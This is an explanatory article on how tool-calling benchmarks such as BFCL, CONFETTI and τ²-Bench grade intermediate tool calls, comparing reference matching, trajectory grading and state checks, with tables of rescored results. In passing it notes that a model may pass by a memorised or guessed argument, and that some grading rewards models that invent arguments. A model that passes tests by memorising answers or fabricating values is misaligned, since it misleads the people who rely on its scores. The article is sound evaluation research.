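# Whether accuracy grading should credit correct intermediate tool calls

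## What can be graded when a model works through tool calls?

Tool calling, or function calling, lets a large language model use external software. On its own, a model only produces text. A developer who wants it to read a calendar, query a database or trade shares gives it a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result, and the model continues from there. Developers call a model that works this way an agent.

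Researchers measure how well agents work through tool calls with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking each attempt right or wrong. A model's accuracy is the share of tasks marked right. Marking is fairly simple when a request takes one call, but when it takes several, someone has to decide how to grade the intermediate calls. For example, an agent that has to buy shares will usually look up the price first. Depending on the benchmark, that lookup may count as an error, be ignored, or be required to pass.

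A turn is everything the model does between one user message and the next. It may contain many steps. A step is a single model response with one or more tool calls, after which the results come back. The trajectory is the full record of a run's calls, results and messages, in order. Papers don't always use these terms consistently. For example, *TRACE* (2026), a paper on training agents by trial and error, calls single steps "thought-action-observation turns".

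### A share order in four calls

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used benchmark from UC Berkeley that tests single calls, parallel calls, whether a model refrains from making a call when none fits, and longer work in an environment that changes as the model acts. For single-turn tasks, BFCL compares abstract syntax trees, which means that a program splits each call into its function name, argument names and values and checks those parts. Patil and colleagues explain in their summary for lay readers that checking a call's structure is much quicker than running every tool, so the benchmark can cover thousands of functions.

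BFCL has added new tasks or checks with each version. The update log in G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the project's code repository, dates the first release to February 2024. Version 2, in August 2024, added tasks from companies and open-source contributors. Version 3, in September 2024, added conversations over several turns and a check on the state of the simulated services. Version 4, in July 2025, added web search, memory management and a test of sensitivity to format. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* documents a software package that still runs the old categories alongside the newer ones and reports an overall accuracy. A "BFCL score" can therefore depend on comparing calls in one category and on checking the state of a simulated environment in another.

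*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper on picking the cheapest adequate model for each request, uses a multi-turn task in a simulated brokerage to show how small errors in tool calls have large consequences. The user first asks the agent to put Omega Industries on a watchlist, and later asks it to buy 150 shares of the company at the current market price. A correct run makes four calls, two in each turn.

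| Tool call | What comes back | Effect on the account |
|---|---|---|
| `get_symbol_by_name(name="Omega Industries")` | the ticker, OMEG | none |
| `add_to_watchlist(stock="OMEG")` | the updated watchlist | OMEG joins the watchlist |
| `get_stock_info(symbol="OMEG")` | the price, 457.23, and other figures | none |
| `place_order(order_type="Buy", symbol="OMEG", price=457.23, amount=150)` | an order number and status | a new buy order |

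The model has to look up the price before placing the order because of how the developers defined the tools. In the definitions that *TRACE* reprints, `place_order` has four required arguments, including the price. The user has given the number of shares but not the price, so the model needs to get the price from `get_stock_info`. It cannot sensibly write both calls in the same step, since the order needs the price that the lookup returns. If it skips the lookup, it has to make up a price or reuse an old one. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an order at 557.23, which is 100 too high per share and 15,000 too high in total.

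Other calls in the sequence have no required order. Adding OMEG to the watchlist and fetching its price both need the ticker, but neither depends on the other. If the user had asked for everything in one message, the two calls could have come in either order or in a single step. Agarwal and colleagues give a similar example, a task about sales tax on three purchases in three cities, where the three calls are independent and any order is correct. A fair grader has to distinguish a necessary order from an accidental one, but a plain list of calls doesn't show which is which.

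### The next call, the trajectory or the end result

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as the piece of logic that scores some aspect of a run. The grader can be a program that applies fixed rules, a second language model, or a person.

Most graders also need a reference solution, the calls or end state that the benchmark's developers recorded as correct. Anthropic recommends writing one for every task to prove that the task is solvable and that the graders work. Many benchmarks also use it as the answer key, so any run that departs from it risks being marked wrong, even if the departure did no harm. Grading by comparison with the reference calls is called reference matching.

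At the narrowest, a grader can examine only the next call. The benchmark supplies the conversation so far, with the earlier calls filled in from the reference, and the grader compares the model's next call with the recorded one. In the share order example, a model that responds to the request to buy by looking up the price of OMEG passes if the reference has that lookup as the next call, but fails if the reference goes straight to the order. Function-calling datasets whose tools exist only as written descriptions use this kind of grading because the tools can't be run. Agarwal and colleagues adopted it for most of their data for that reason, as their queries involve thousands of different tools, many of them private.

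A grader can also assess the whole trajectory, as in benchmarks designed to measure how an agent works and some benchmarks for agents that operate graphical interfaces. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) reports final-answer accuracy alongside metrics for whether the required tools appear in the right order and whether their inputs have the right format and values. For tasks without a recorded trajectory, it uses a language model to judge the run. The strictest trajectory grading requires the same sequence of actions as the reference. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) says this can be unfair because agents often need exploratory steps that the dataset does not contain.

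The remaining option is a state check, which ignores the calls and compares the environment's final state with the expected one. Benchmarks with a simulated environment, such as τ-bench, use this check. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated retail and airline customers. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that a task there counts as solved if the run ends in a state equivalent to a target state, which a reference sequence of calls produces, so only the effects of the reference calls matter. For the share order, the check would find OMEG on the watchlist and a buy order for 150 shares at 457.23. It would not detect the ticker lookup or the price lookup, because neither changes the account.

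Some tasks, such as looking up Omega Industries' stock price, change nothing, so the grader has to check the final answer. But an agent's final message is poor evidence of what it did. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent, which may report that the flight is booked, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Outcome grading scores only the final state or final answer, while process grading scores the steps that led there. Many benchmarks combine the two. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four tool-calling benchmarks, describes τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, as combining database checks with tests of the agent's actions and of what it told the user.

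BFCL's multi-turn categories grade both the final state and the results of tool calls. They use run-to-completion scoring, in which the model keeps calling tools and seeing the results until it stops or reaches a limit, and the grader then assesses the whole turn. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the final state must equal the state that the reference calls produce, and every result that the reference calls return must appear somewhere among the model's results. The grader never compares the intermediate calls themselves with the reference.

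### Three meanings of crediting a step

Vaghasiya and colleagues define a false negative as a run that the benchmark fails but an expert would pass, and a false positive as one that the benchmark passes but an expert would fail. People who want benchmarks to "credit intermediate steps" may have either error in mind, or neither, because the phrase covers three separate proposals.

The most modest option is to stop penalising valid steps. If the agent makes a sensible call that isn't in the reference, the grader should neither count it as a mistake nor give marks for it. This corrects false negatives without changing the standard of success.

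Partial credit gives a run that fails to complete the task a score between zero and full marks, depending on how far it got. Anthropic argues for it with the example of a support agent that identifies the customer's problem and verifies their identity but fails to process the refund. This agent is clearly better than one that fails immediately, but pass-or-fail grading gives both a zero. Partial credit changes the scoring scale, and a grader can adopt it even if all its earlier pass-or-fail judgments were correct.

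Another proposal, aimed at false positives, is to require correct steps even when the result is right. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) gives the example of two agents that reach the same answer by different reasoning and look equally good if only answer accuracy is reported. The paper also warns that comparing a trajectory with a single reference can make the assessment less accurate, so it argues for grading the process while accepting valid alternatives.

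These proposals would grade three runs of the share order differently. In the first, the agent makes the four correct calls and also checks the account balance before buying. In the second, it gets the ticker, the watchlist and the price right, but then orders 1,500 shares. In the third, it never looks up the price but places the order at exactly 457.23. That could be a lucky guess, or the public benchmark may have been in the model's training data, a possibility Agarwal and colleagues raise for most of the datasets they use.

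| Run | Exact match with the reference calls | Outcome grading, valid steps not penalised | The same, plus partial credit | The same, plus required steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra balance check, correct order | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Three correct calls, then 1,500 shares | fail | fail | part marks | fail |
| No price lookup, correct order | fail | pass | pass | fail |

Someone can accept the first proposal without giving the tenfold order part marks. The balance check did no harm and was arguably prudent, so failing that run reflects the choice of reference rather than the agent's performance. In the tenfold order run, three of the four calls were right, but the user asked for 150 shares and now has an order for 1,500. For a firm deciding whether to let the agent trade, that run is a failure, and arguably a worse one than stopping after the price lookup. A researcher comparing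 two weak models might still want to know which gets as far as the order.

A grader who accepts the balance check does not have to fail the run with the unexplained price. If only the outcome counts, that run passes, because the user got exactly the order they asked for. The argument for failing it is that the same behaviour would go wrong as soon as the price changed, but this run's outcome cannot settle what would happen in future runs. BFCL's multi-turn rule would, however, fail the run, because the model's results do not include the result of the price lookup.

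Requiring steps also takes a list of them, and reference solutions are an inconsistent source for that list. *TRACE* reprints another BFCL conversation with the same trading tools, in which the user asks for the latest trading details of Quasar Ltd. The reference calls `get_stock_info` with the ticker QUAS without first looking up the ticker, although the reference for Omega Industries includes that lookup. A grader that treated each reference as the list of required calls would require the lookup for Omega but not for Quasar. If it also forbade extra calls, an agent that looked up Quasar's ticker instead of guessing it would fail.

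In practice, the three proposals are often combined. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) prints the instructions for its judge, a language model that decides whether an agent's trajectory satisfies the request. Under these instructions, the judge should accept alternative tools and orders if they satisfy the task, penalise missing required steps, and, on long tasks, consider credit for partial completion. Each instruction is defensible, but the last two can conflict on the same run. An agent that covers the main stages of a long task but omits one required step has earned both a penalty and some credit, and the instructions give no rule for weighing them.

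## How does a correct intermediate call come to be marked as an error?

Reference matching usually marks a correct intermediate call as an error because the reference lists every call the turn needs, while the model has made only the first and is waiting for its result. Correct calls also fail when the reference allows only one order of calls or one way of doing the task.

### From the text of a call to a verdict

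In the second turn of the share order, the reference solution calls `get_stock_info` for the price and then `place_order` for 150 shares at 457.23.

The grader first parses the model's output into syntax trees, each with the function name at the root and a branch for every argument. Parsing removes differences that have no effect, such as extra spaces. If parsing fails, the grader has nothing to compare and scores the task zero. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) reports that a BFCL score rose from 0.00 to 0.96 when the researchers replaced two components of the software around the model at the same time. Replacing either one alone did not restore parsing.

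The grader then compares the trees with the reference:

1. The number of calls. The reference has two, so the model must make two.
2. The function names. A call to `get_order_details` can't stand in for `place_order`.
3. The argument names. Required arguments must be there, and an argument that the function doesn't have is an error.
4. The types. The number 150 passes, but the text "150" does not.
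5. The values. BFCL stores each expected value as a list of acceptable alternatives, so its developers can allow more than one spelling.

One mismatch fails the whole task. That strictness makes sense for a share order, where a single wrong value can turn a "Buy" into a "Sell". But the same checks produce strange results when runs split the task differently.

| What the model does | What the grader reads | Comparison with the reference | Verdict |
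|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the price and waits | first response | one call instead of two | fail |
| Requests the price and orders at a guessed 557.23 in the same step | first response | everything right except the price | fail |
| Requests the price and orders at a guessed 457.23 in the same step | first response | everything matches | pass |
| Checks the account balance, requests the price, then orders correctly | all calls in the turn | three calls instead of two | fail |

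The model that requests the price and waits is doing the task properly. If the grader treats its first response as the complete answer, it finds one call instead of two and marks the run as failed. No model can pass this version of the task except by a lucky or memorised guess, because the price in the reference order comes from a result that the model hasn't received yet. A developer who chose between models on this score would favour those that invent arguments.

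Reading all the calls in the turn fixes this, but the run with the balance check still fails because it has the wrong number of calls. If the model had requested the balance and the price together, and the grader had read only that response, the number of calls would have been right, but the run would have failed because of a mismatched function name.

### Independent and dependent calls

Whether a model can put all its calls in one response depends on how they are connected. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, describe a solution as a graph $G = (C, E)$. $C$ is the set of calls, and $E$ contains an arrow from one call to another whenever the second needs the first one's result. Calls are independent if $E$ is empty. For a dependent call $c_j$, the arguments are a function of the user's request $x$ and of earlier results:

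$$a_j = \phi_j(x, o_{i_1}, \dots, o_{i_m})$$

where each $o$ is the result of an earlier call. In the second turn of the share order, $C$ contains the price lookup and the order, and $E$ has one arrow between them. For the three sales-tax calculations in three cities, $E$ is empty, since the user has already supplied everything that each call needs.

Popescu and colleagues point out that the calls in BFCL's single-turn, multi-call tasks are all independent, so a model can write them all at once and can pass with a single response. Cases that are impossible to pass arise when someone applies the same method to conversations with calls that depend on earlier ones.

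Single-response grading fails a model that makes its calls one at a time, even when the calls are independent. A model that calculates the tax for Chicago and waits for the result before moving on to Sacramento has made only one of the three expected calls, though in real use it would still finish the job, but more slowly.

This makes some low scores hard to interpret. After Popescu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it scored 94.3% on BFCL's simple tasks, which need one call, but 2.5% on its parallel tasks, which need several independent calls to one function. The released instruction-tuned version scored 87.5% on the parallel tasks. The fine-tuned model may be bad at working out several calls, but it would score about the same if it made the first call correctly and then stopped to wait for the result. Grading a single response can't distinguish these two cases.

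### Why designers grade this way

Graders that read a single response don't have to run the tools, which would be slow, or impossible when the tools exist only as written descriptions. Running tasks to the end also costs much more. When Agarwal and colleagues let models continue through BFCL's multi-turn tasks for up to 21 calls, seven of the eight models reached the limit every time. The software had to resend the conversation for each call, so with these models a multi-turn task cost 130 to 320 times as much as a single-turn one. Multi-turn tasks made up 1.5% of the test set but 69% of the total cost of their system for choosing models.

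Comparing syntax trees also gives the same verdict every time for the same output. Agarwal and colleagues tried using a strong language model as the judge instead, but it was expensive, its verdicts varied, and it often accepted calls with slightly wrong argument values. They also tried measuring how similar a call's text was to the reference, but calls that did the wrong thing could still score highly.

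The second design choice is to restart from the reference history. Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues (2025) explain why in *CONFETTI*. CONFETTI is an Amazon benchmark of 109 conversations in which a human annotator played both the user and the agent, using 86 sets of functions for tasks such as booking travel and managing meetings. The functions have no working code, so each conversation stores fixed results.

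An agent under test can easily leave the path the annotator took, and Alkhouli and colleagues discuss three ways to handle this. A second language model can play the user and respond to whatever the agent does, but its mistakes can obscure the agent's performance. A fixed script can supply the user's turns, but this penalises agents that depart from the expected path. CONFETTI uses the third method, giving the agent a history taken from the reference and grading only its next call. An early mistake then can't affect later examples, and every model faces the same situation. Alkhouli and colleagues call this turn-level evaluation, although a turn with three calls in sequence produces three examples, one for each step.

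*HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for phone assistants, also grades snapshots of a conversation to find faults that a score for the finished task would hide. An earlier version of Agarwal and colleagues' evaluation divided BFCL's multi-turn conversations into one record per user turn, replayed the reference calls to build the history, and scored each turn separately by syntax-tree matching. Each of these records can cover several dependent calls, so a model that makes only the first one can fail, as in the share order example.

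Restarting the history also discards valid work. Suppose a model looks up the OMEG share price in the first turn, while adding the company to the watchlist. A strict grader fails that turn for the extra call. The next turn begins from the reference history, which doesn't contain the price, so the model has to look it up again. In a real conversation, it could have used the first result if it was recent enough.

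Grading errors can also raise a model's score. Alkhouli and colleagues warn that a correct history works as a set of examples, from which the model can pick up the reference's style and even learn which calls depend on which. They think this may inflate scores later in a conversation, and suggest it as a reason why Llama 3.1 405B seemed to do better in longer ones.

Recording only one solution saves labour because an annotator has to solve the task only once, but the grader then treats every other solution as a mistake, and sometimes the recorded solution is itself wrong. When Agarwal and colleagues reviewed CONFETTI's reference calls, they found a conversation in which the agent had calculated the distances to two New York airports, JFK and Newark, but not to LaGuardia. The reference call then searched for flights to LaGuardia without calculating that distance. A model that calculated it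 first would have been right, but the original grading would have marked it wrong. Agarwal and colleagues corrected 69 reference calls in total, and classed this as one of six errors in logic or in keeping track of the conversation.

Grading against a single recorded route also affects judgments about when to call a tool. In a separate test, Alkhouli and colleagues compared the type of each response with the annotator's and found that models often called a function where the annotator had informed the user or asked a question, which they describe as falsely triggering calls. The comparison would also count a useful extra lookup as a false trigger, though many of these calls may well have been unnecessary.

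### Asking for the first call only

CONFETTI's prompt covers the case of a model that requests the price and waits. If the task needs several calls, the prompt instructs the model to output only the first call in the chain. The benchmark then adds the reference call and its stored result to the history and prompts the model for the next one.

For the share order, the correct answer to the first example would be only the price lookup, so the model that waits for the price would pass. The second example would include the price of 457.23, and the correct answer would be the order. The model would never have to guess an argument that depends on an earlier result, and the grader still wouldn't have to run any tools.

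This matters for a fair share of CONFETTI, where 93 of the 313 user turns need two or more calls. To score such a chain, Alkhouli and colleagues multiply the scores of its steps:

$$p(a_1, \dots, a_J) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} p(a_j \mid \text{reference calls and results before } j)$$

A model that scores 0.5 on each step gets 0.25 on a chain of two calls and 0.125 on a chain of three, even though it is no worse at the later steps. The best result on chains of two was 21.46%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models date from 2024, so this figure is weak evidence about current ones. It also doesn't measure how often a model would complete a chain on its own, because the benchmark corrects the history after every step.

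The prompt doesn't help a model that checks the balance first, since each example still has one expected call. It also leaves the order fixed where several orders would work. In Alkhouli and colleagues' main illustration, a user wants to fly from Manila to Naples. The annotator looks up the airport code for Manila, then the code for Naples, and then searches for flights. The search depends on both codes, but the two lookups are independent, so neither is "the first call in the chain". A model that starts with Naples makes a correct call that doesn't match the reference.

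The function for looking up airport codes also takes a list of places. A model might reasonably request both codes in one call, but that call would match neither of the annotator's two lookups.

### Accepting any order

A grader can ignore the order of independent calls. For each reference call, it looks for a matching model call that it hasn't already used. The response passes if every reference call has a match and no model calls are left over. BFCL's parallel tasks work this way, so the three sales-tax calls can appear in any of their six orders.

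Ignoring call order is only safe when $E$ is empty. In the second turn of the share order, a grader that did this would accept a run that placed the order before looking up the price, if the guessed price was right. To avoid that, the benchmark has to store the arrows in $E$ as well as the calls. Ignoring call order also doesn't fix the grading of the balance check, or of a model whose calls come in separate responses when the grader reads only one.

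### Listing several routes

Designers can also record more than one valid solution. BFCL does this for individual values, but listing whole runs quickly becomes unwieldy. If the user had asked for the watchlist and the shares in a single message, the ticker lookup would have to come first. The watchlist call could then come before, between or after the price lookup and the order, or share a step with either of them, which makes five valid arrangements of four calls. Allowing one optional balance check at any point brings the total to 46.

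A grader that stored the dependency graph could accept all five arrangements without listing them. It would still need a separate rule for harmless extra calls, and it wouldn't accept a solution that used different tools. The designers have to think of each alternative beforehand, and a capable model may find one they missed.

Wang and colleagues vary the conversations in another way. They built 2,310 test cases in which the assistant asks for one or several details at a time and the user answers some or all of the questions. These cases test whether a model can cope with different conversations, but each one still puts the model on a path that the designers chose.

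### Mismatched arguments are a separate problem

Reference matching also marks correct calls as errors for reasons unrelated to splitting a task. For example, a model may write "IL" where the reference has "Illinois". Agarwal and colleagues found that BFCL's syntax-tree checker rejected a book search because the keywords "haunted house" and "mystery" were in the opposite order from the reference. It rejected another call for omitting a page number, even though the default was the expected value. It also treated "15 June" and "15th June" as different dates.

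These argument mismatches are also false negatives, but they can occur in a task with a single call, and they need different repairs. Agarwal and colleagues ignore the order of items in such lists, read default values from the function's description, and convert text and dates to a standard form before comparing them. For longer text, they also accept a value if a small language model rates it as similar enough to the reference. These changes don't help a model that requests the share price and waits, because every argument in its call is already right. The large gains they measured from their improved checker are therefore mostly evidence about grading arguments, not about grading intermediate calls.

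Some argument mismatches are real errors by the model, whereas rejecting "IL" is an error by the grader. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a model writing `expression` for an argument named `math_expression`. A person can see what the model meant, but the function would reject the call. The paper's system improves the agent by rewriting such calls before they reach the function, and it also fixes other faults such as wrong types. BFCL scores rose by 14.2 percentage points with these rewrites and better prompts together, and by 5.8 with better prompts alone.

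An auditor can tell the two kinds of false negative apart by correcting the argument's form and grading the run again. If the run now passes, the argument's form was the problem. If it still fails because a call is missing, extra or out of order, the problem is how the benchmark requires the model to split the task. Some runs have both problems, and fixing only one leaves the score at zero.

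## How much do scores change when the grading is corrected?

Correcting a benchmark's grading can change a model's score by anywhere from 2 or 3 percentage points to more than 50. Researchers have traced almost none of that change to intermediate calls, and no published measurement isolates their effect. The largest explained gain comes from comparing tool-call arguments more fairly.

Errors in both directions affect a score. Suppose a benchmark has $N$ runs, and its grader wrongly fails $a$ of them and wrongly passes $b$. Then

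$$\text{corrected accuracy} - \text{reported accuracy} = \frac{a - b}{N}$$

A grader can therefore make many mistakes and still report roughly the right score if the two kinds of mistake cancel out. Measuring how much penalised intermediate calls matter would also require splitting $a$ into runs that failed because of how the model divided up the task and runs that failed for any other reason.

### The same outputs under two checkers

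Agarwal and colleagues made the largest measurement. They graded GPT-5.3-chat's answers to 155,611 queries from five datasets with both BFCL's syntax-tree checker and their own more tolerant one. Accuracy was 35.08% with BFCL's checker and 85.84% with theirs.

| Dataset | Queries | BFCL's checker | Tolerant checker | Change in points | Net gain in queries passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn | 2,351 | 84.13% | 86.73% | +2.6 | 61 |
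| Glaive | 83,814 | 43.99% | 88.46% | +44.5 | 37,275 |
| xLAM-60K | 60,000 | 17.35% | 82.32% | +65.0 | 38,979 |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.73% | 86.49% | +26.8 | 2,392 |
| CONFETTI | 506 | 0.00% | 53.16% | +53.2 | 269 |
| All | 155,611 | 35.08% | 85.84% | +50.8 | 78,976 |

Glaive, xLAM-60K and Hermes are public collections of tool-calling examples from Glaive AI, Salesforce and Nous Research. Overall, 79,446 queries passed only under the tolerant checker, and 470 passed only under BFCL's.

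On BFCL's own single-turn tasks the difference is 2.6 points, or 61 of 2,351 queries, so the 51-point gap doesn't mean that BFCL's leaderboard understates models by 51 points. Glaive and xLAM-60K account for about 97% of the net gain. BFCL's checker works well on BFCL's data but fails on data with other conventions. The score of exactly 0.00% on CONFETTI suggests that the checker can't read the data, rather than that the model can't do any of the tasks.

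BFCL's checker marked some calls wrong even though they were identical to the reference. One task was to find the elements common to three lists of numbers, and the model passed all three lists to the function, as the reference did. But BFCL also uses lists to store alternative acceptable values, so the checker treated the three lists as alternatives and marked the call wrong for not giving just one of them. In another task, an argument contained a nested object with login details for two services. The checker had no entry for that data type, so it crashed and marked the answer wrong.

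The grading faults that Agarwal and colleagues describe all concern details within a single call: the order of a list, an omitted default, the spelling of a date or the structure of a value. Fixing these faults doesn't help a model that makes a sensible extra call, or one that waits for a result before making the next call. Agarwal and colleagues also left BFCL's multi-turn tasks out of this comparison. As far as their analysis goes, none of the 51 points comes from crediting intermediate calls. Some of the 14% of queries that fail under the tolerant checker may fail because of such calls, but we can't tell how many from this comparison.

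The tolerant checker can also be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues assume it is always right when they count every query that only it passes as a false negative by BFCL's checker. They tested it with unit tests, a manual review of random entries and a language model as judge. But for longer text, it accepts any value with a similarity score of at least 0.85 out of 1. Two messages that differ in one important word might pass, so 85.84% could be slightly too high.

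### Corrected references in CONFETTI

A better checker can't help when the reference is wrong. In the November 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues report correcting 71 reference calls in CONFETTI, or 14% of its 506 entries, up from 69 in the May version. They also reworded the user's messages in 86 entries, nearly always to add a year. For example, a user might ask to fly "on the 25th of December" when the reference expected 25 December 2023, and a model had no way to know the year. In total they changed 138 entries, or 27%.

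The May version sorts its 69 corrections by type:

| Fault in the reference call | Corrections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument value | 21 | the checking account's number, when the user asked about savings |
| Format that the function doesn't allow | 16 | a time with the hour 24 |
| Wrong function | 14 | general policy details, when the user asked what the insurance covers |
| Wrong text | 7 | "Secret Santa" as the email subject, when the user said "white elephant" |
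| Faulty logic or a skipped step | 6 | the flight search for LaGuardia without its distance |
| Wrong date or time | 5 | 09:20 UTC for an appointment at 4:20 PM Eastern |

Only the six corrections for faulty logic or a skipped step, 1.2% of the dataset, clearly concern how the agent should proceed through a task. Adding all 14 wrong functions, some of which may have been a different but sensible next step, brings the share to 4%. These percentages are upper limits on how much such faults could lower a model's score, because a model that would have failed an entry anyway loses no points from a bad reference.

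They cover only the faults that the review caught. GPT-5 checked every entry, and a human reviewer then accepted, rejected or rewrote its suggestions, so no human looked at the references that GPT-5 marked as correct. The review checked only whether the reference was a correct next call, not whether another call would also be valid. An entry where the annotator looked up Manila's airport code first would therefore have passed, even though starting with Naples works just as well.

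### From matching calls to running turns to completion

In the May version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues say they graded BFCL's multi-turn tasks by matching each turn's calls against the reference. In the November version, they say they ran each turn to completion and checked the resulting state. If matching had been penalising many valid intermediate calls, scores should have gone up in the November version.

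The overall accuracies don't show how much the corrected grading changed scores, because the test data changed too. GPT-5.3-chat scored 83.6% in May and 75.6% in November, but the May data included Glaive, which is mostly easy. In November, Glaive became a separate test, and a harder dataset, FunReason-MT, was added to the main one. However, both versions report accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn tasks alone.

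| Model | May, 148 records | November, 150 records | Change in points | Correct turns that include a failed call (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.0% | 77.3% | +4.3 | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 67.6% | 62.0% | −5.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 62.8% | 64.7% | +1.9 | 29.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61.5% | 68.0% | +6.5 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.8% | 60.7% | −0.1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 60.8% | 65.3% | +4.5 | 27.0% |
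| GPT-5-nano | 55.4% | 58.0% | +2.6 | 29.9% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41.2% | 39.3% | −1.9 | 45.0% |

Five models' scores rose, three fell, and the average rose by 1.5 points, which is well within what chance could produce. The records come from different samples, and with about 150 in each, one model's score can easily differ by 10 points between two samples. The models' behaviour also varies between runs. When Agarwal and colleagues ran an earlier set of models 20 times on each query, about 30% of the outcomes on multi-turn tasks were right in some runs and wrong in others.

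The two versions may have graded these tasks the same way. In May, GPT-5.4 cost about twice as much per query as Kimi-K2.5 on BFCL's single-turn tasks but 30 times as much on the multi-turn ones. The November costs show the same jump. The November version explains that the test software required a tool call in every response, so most models kept going to the limit of 21 calls. Kimi-K2.5's API didn't enforce the requirement, so Kimi-K2.5 could stop after two or three.

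The GPT models were therefore probably making long series of calls in May too. A reference for one turn usually has only a few calls, so strict matching would have failed nearly all of those runs, yet GPT-5.4 scored 73.0%. The May scores may already have come from a state check, or from matching only some of the calls. Either way, the 1.5-point rise can't be used to estimate how much penalising intermediate calls lowers scores.

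### Correct turns that include a failed call

The last column of the table comes closer to measuring intermediate steps directly. Depending on the model, 12% to 45% of correct turns included at least one failed call. A grader that marked every such turn wrong would lower the models' accuracy by roughly 10 to 19 points. That estimate multiplies each model's November accuracy by its share of correct turns with a failed call. It is rough because the shares come from all 1,490 multi-turn records and the accuracies from only 150 of them.

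These points measure the value of letting a model recover from mistakes. A failed call is usually an error, such as a wrong file name, so the figure doesn't show how often graders mark down correct calls. The table also doesn't count turns with successful extra calls, such as a check of the account balance. That count would mean little for seven of the eight models, because the software forced them to make extra calls on every turn.

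The forced calls also make the failed-call figures harder to interpret. Suppose an agent has bought the 150 shares of OMEG and must now call another tool. If it tries to add OMEG to the watchlist again and gets an error, the turn might count as a recovery from a failed call, although there was nothing to recover from. If it places a second order instead, it fails a task it had already finished. Forced calls can also help a model, because the grader requires the results of the reference lookups to appear somewhere in the run, and an extra call may happen to return a missing one.

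Kimi-K2.5 is the clearest case because it ended 97% of its turns itself. Of its correct turns, 17.5% included a failed call. It ranked second on the multi-turn tasks, despite having the lowest accuracy of the eight models across all datasets combined. Its ability to stop may have helped, but 150 records are too few to be sure.

### A dataset that still matches calls by position

FunReason-MT makes up 26% of the November test set, and its grading is the kind most likely to penalise valid steps. Its tasks come from simulated environments similar to BFCL's, with file systems and messaging services, but the public release lacks the starting state needed to run the calls. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compare the model's first call with the first reference call, its second with the second, and so on.

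Suppose the reference solution is to change into a folder and then open a file. If a model lists the available folders first, every later call moves down one position and none of them match. Another model might change folder and wait to see whether that worked, so it has made only one of the two calls. Both models fail, although both would probably finish the job in real use.

Some models did much worse under this grading than on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. Kimi-K2.5 scored 68.0% on the BFCL tasks and 11.8% on FunReason-MT. Qwen-3.5-9B improved, from 39.3% to 58.3%. The tasks differ as well as the grading, so position matching may not be the cause of Kimi-K2.5's low score. Kimi-K2.5 also scored only 39.0% on xLAM-60K, where each query takes a single turn, so it may have had a more general problem, such as replying in text when the grader expected a call.

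All eight models failed the same roughly 610 of the 2,559 queries in the FunReason-MT test set, or about 24%. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is more likely to be broken than the model is to be incapable. One attempt from each of eight models is weaker evidence than that, and some of these tasks are surely just hard. Still, a researcher who read a few hundred of these failures and counted how many took a valid route would have a better estimate of how much corrected grading changes scores than any now available.

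### Experts against the official verdict

Vaghasiya and colleagues compared official verdicts with human ones on complete runs from four benchmarks. The runs included the requests, calls, results, state changes and final replies. Three expert annotators decided whether each run had achieved what the user wanted, and settled disagreements by discussion. The review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per run for all three annotators together.

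| Benchmark | Grading | Model tested | Runs | Disagreements with experts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | database state and checks on the reply | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | language model checks the answer's claims | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | syntax trees and simulated state | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | language model judges the run | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
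| All | | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench test agents on tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software.

Some of the grading errors favour the model, so an error rate of 18.5% doesn't mean that scores are 18.5 points too low. Vaghasiya and colleagues give the direction of the errors only for τ²-Bench, where they found eight false negatives and three false positives. Correcting all 11 would raise the score by $(8-3)/112$, or 4.5 points. The other 81 disagreements could have made the official scores too low or too high.

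The false negative that they describe in detail came from a wrong expected total, not from intermediate calls. A customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent made all five expected calls, left the database in the expected state, and reported \$708, the sum of \$402 and \$306 for the two remaining reservations. The grader failed the run because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included the reservations the customer was cancelling.

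If the other seven false negatives all came from penalising intermediate steps, that would account for 6.3 points. The true figure is probably much lower, because Vaghasiya and colleagues attribute the false negatives to strict comparison of the database and to checks on what the agent told the user. A lookup doesn't change the database or what the agent tells the user.

In the false positive they describe, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without returning anything. The run passed because the unchanged database matched the expected state. That verdict may be less clearly wrong than they suggest. The expected state included no returns, so the benchmark's designers may have thought the agent should refuse, perhaps because of the shop's rules, in which case the experts misjudged the run.

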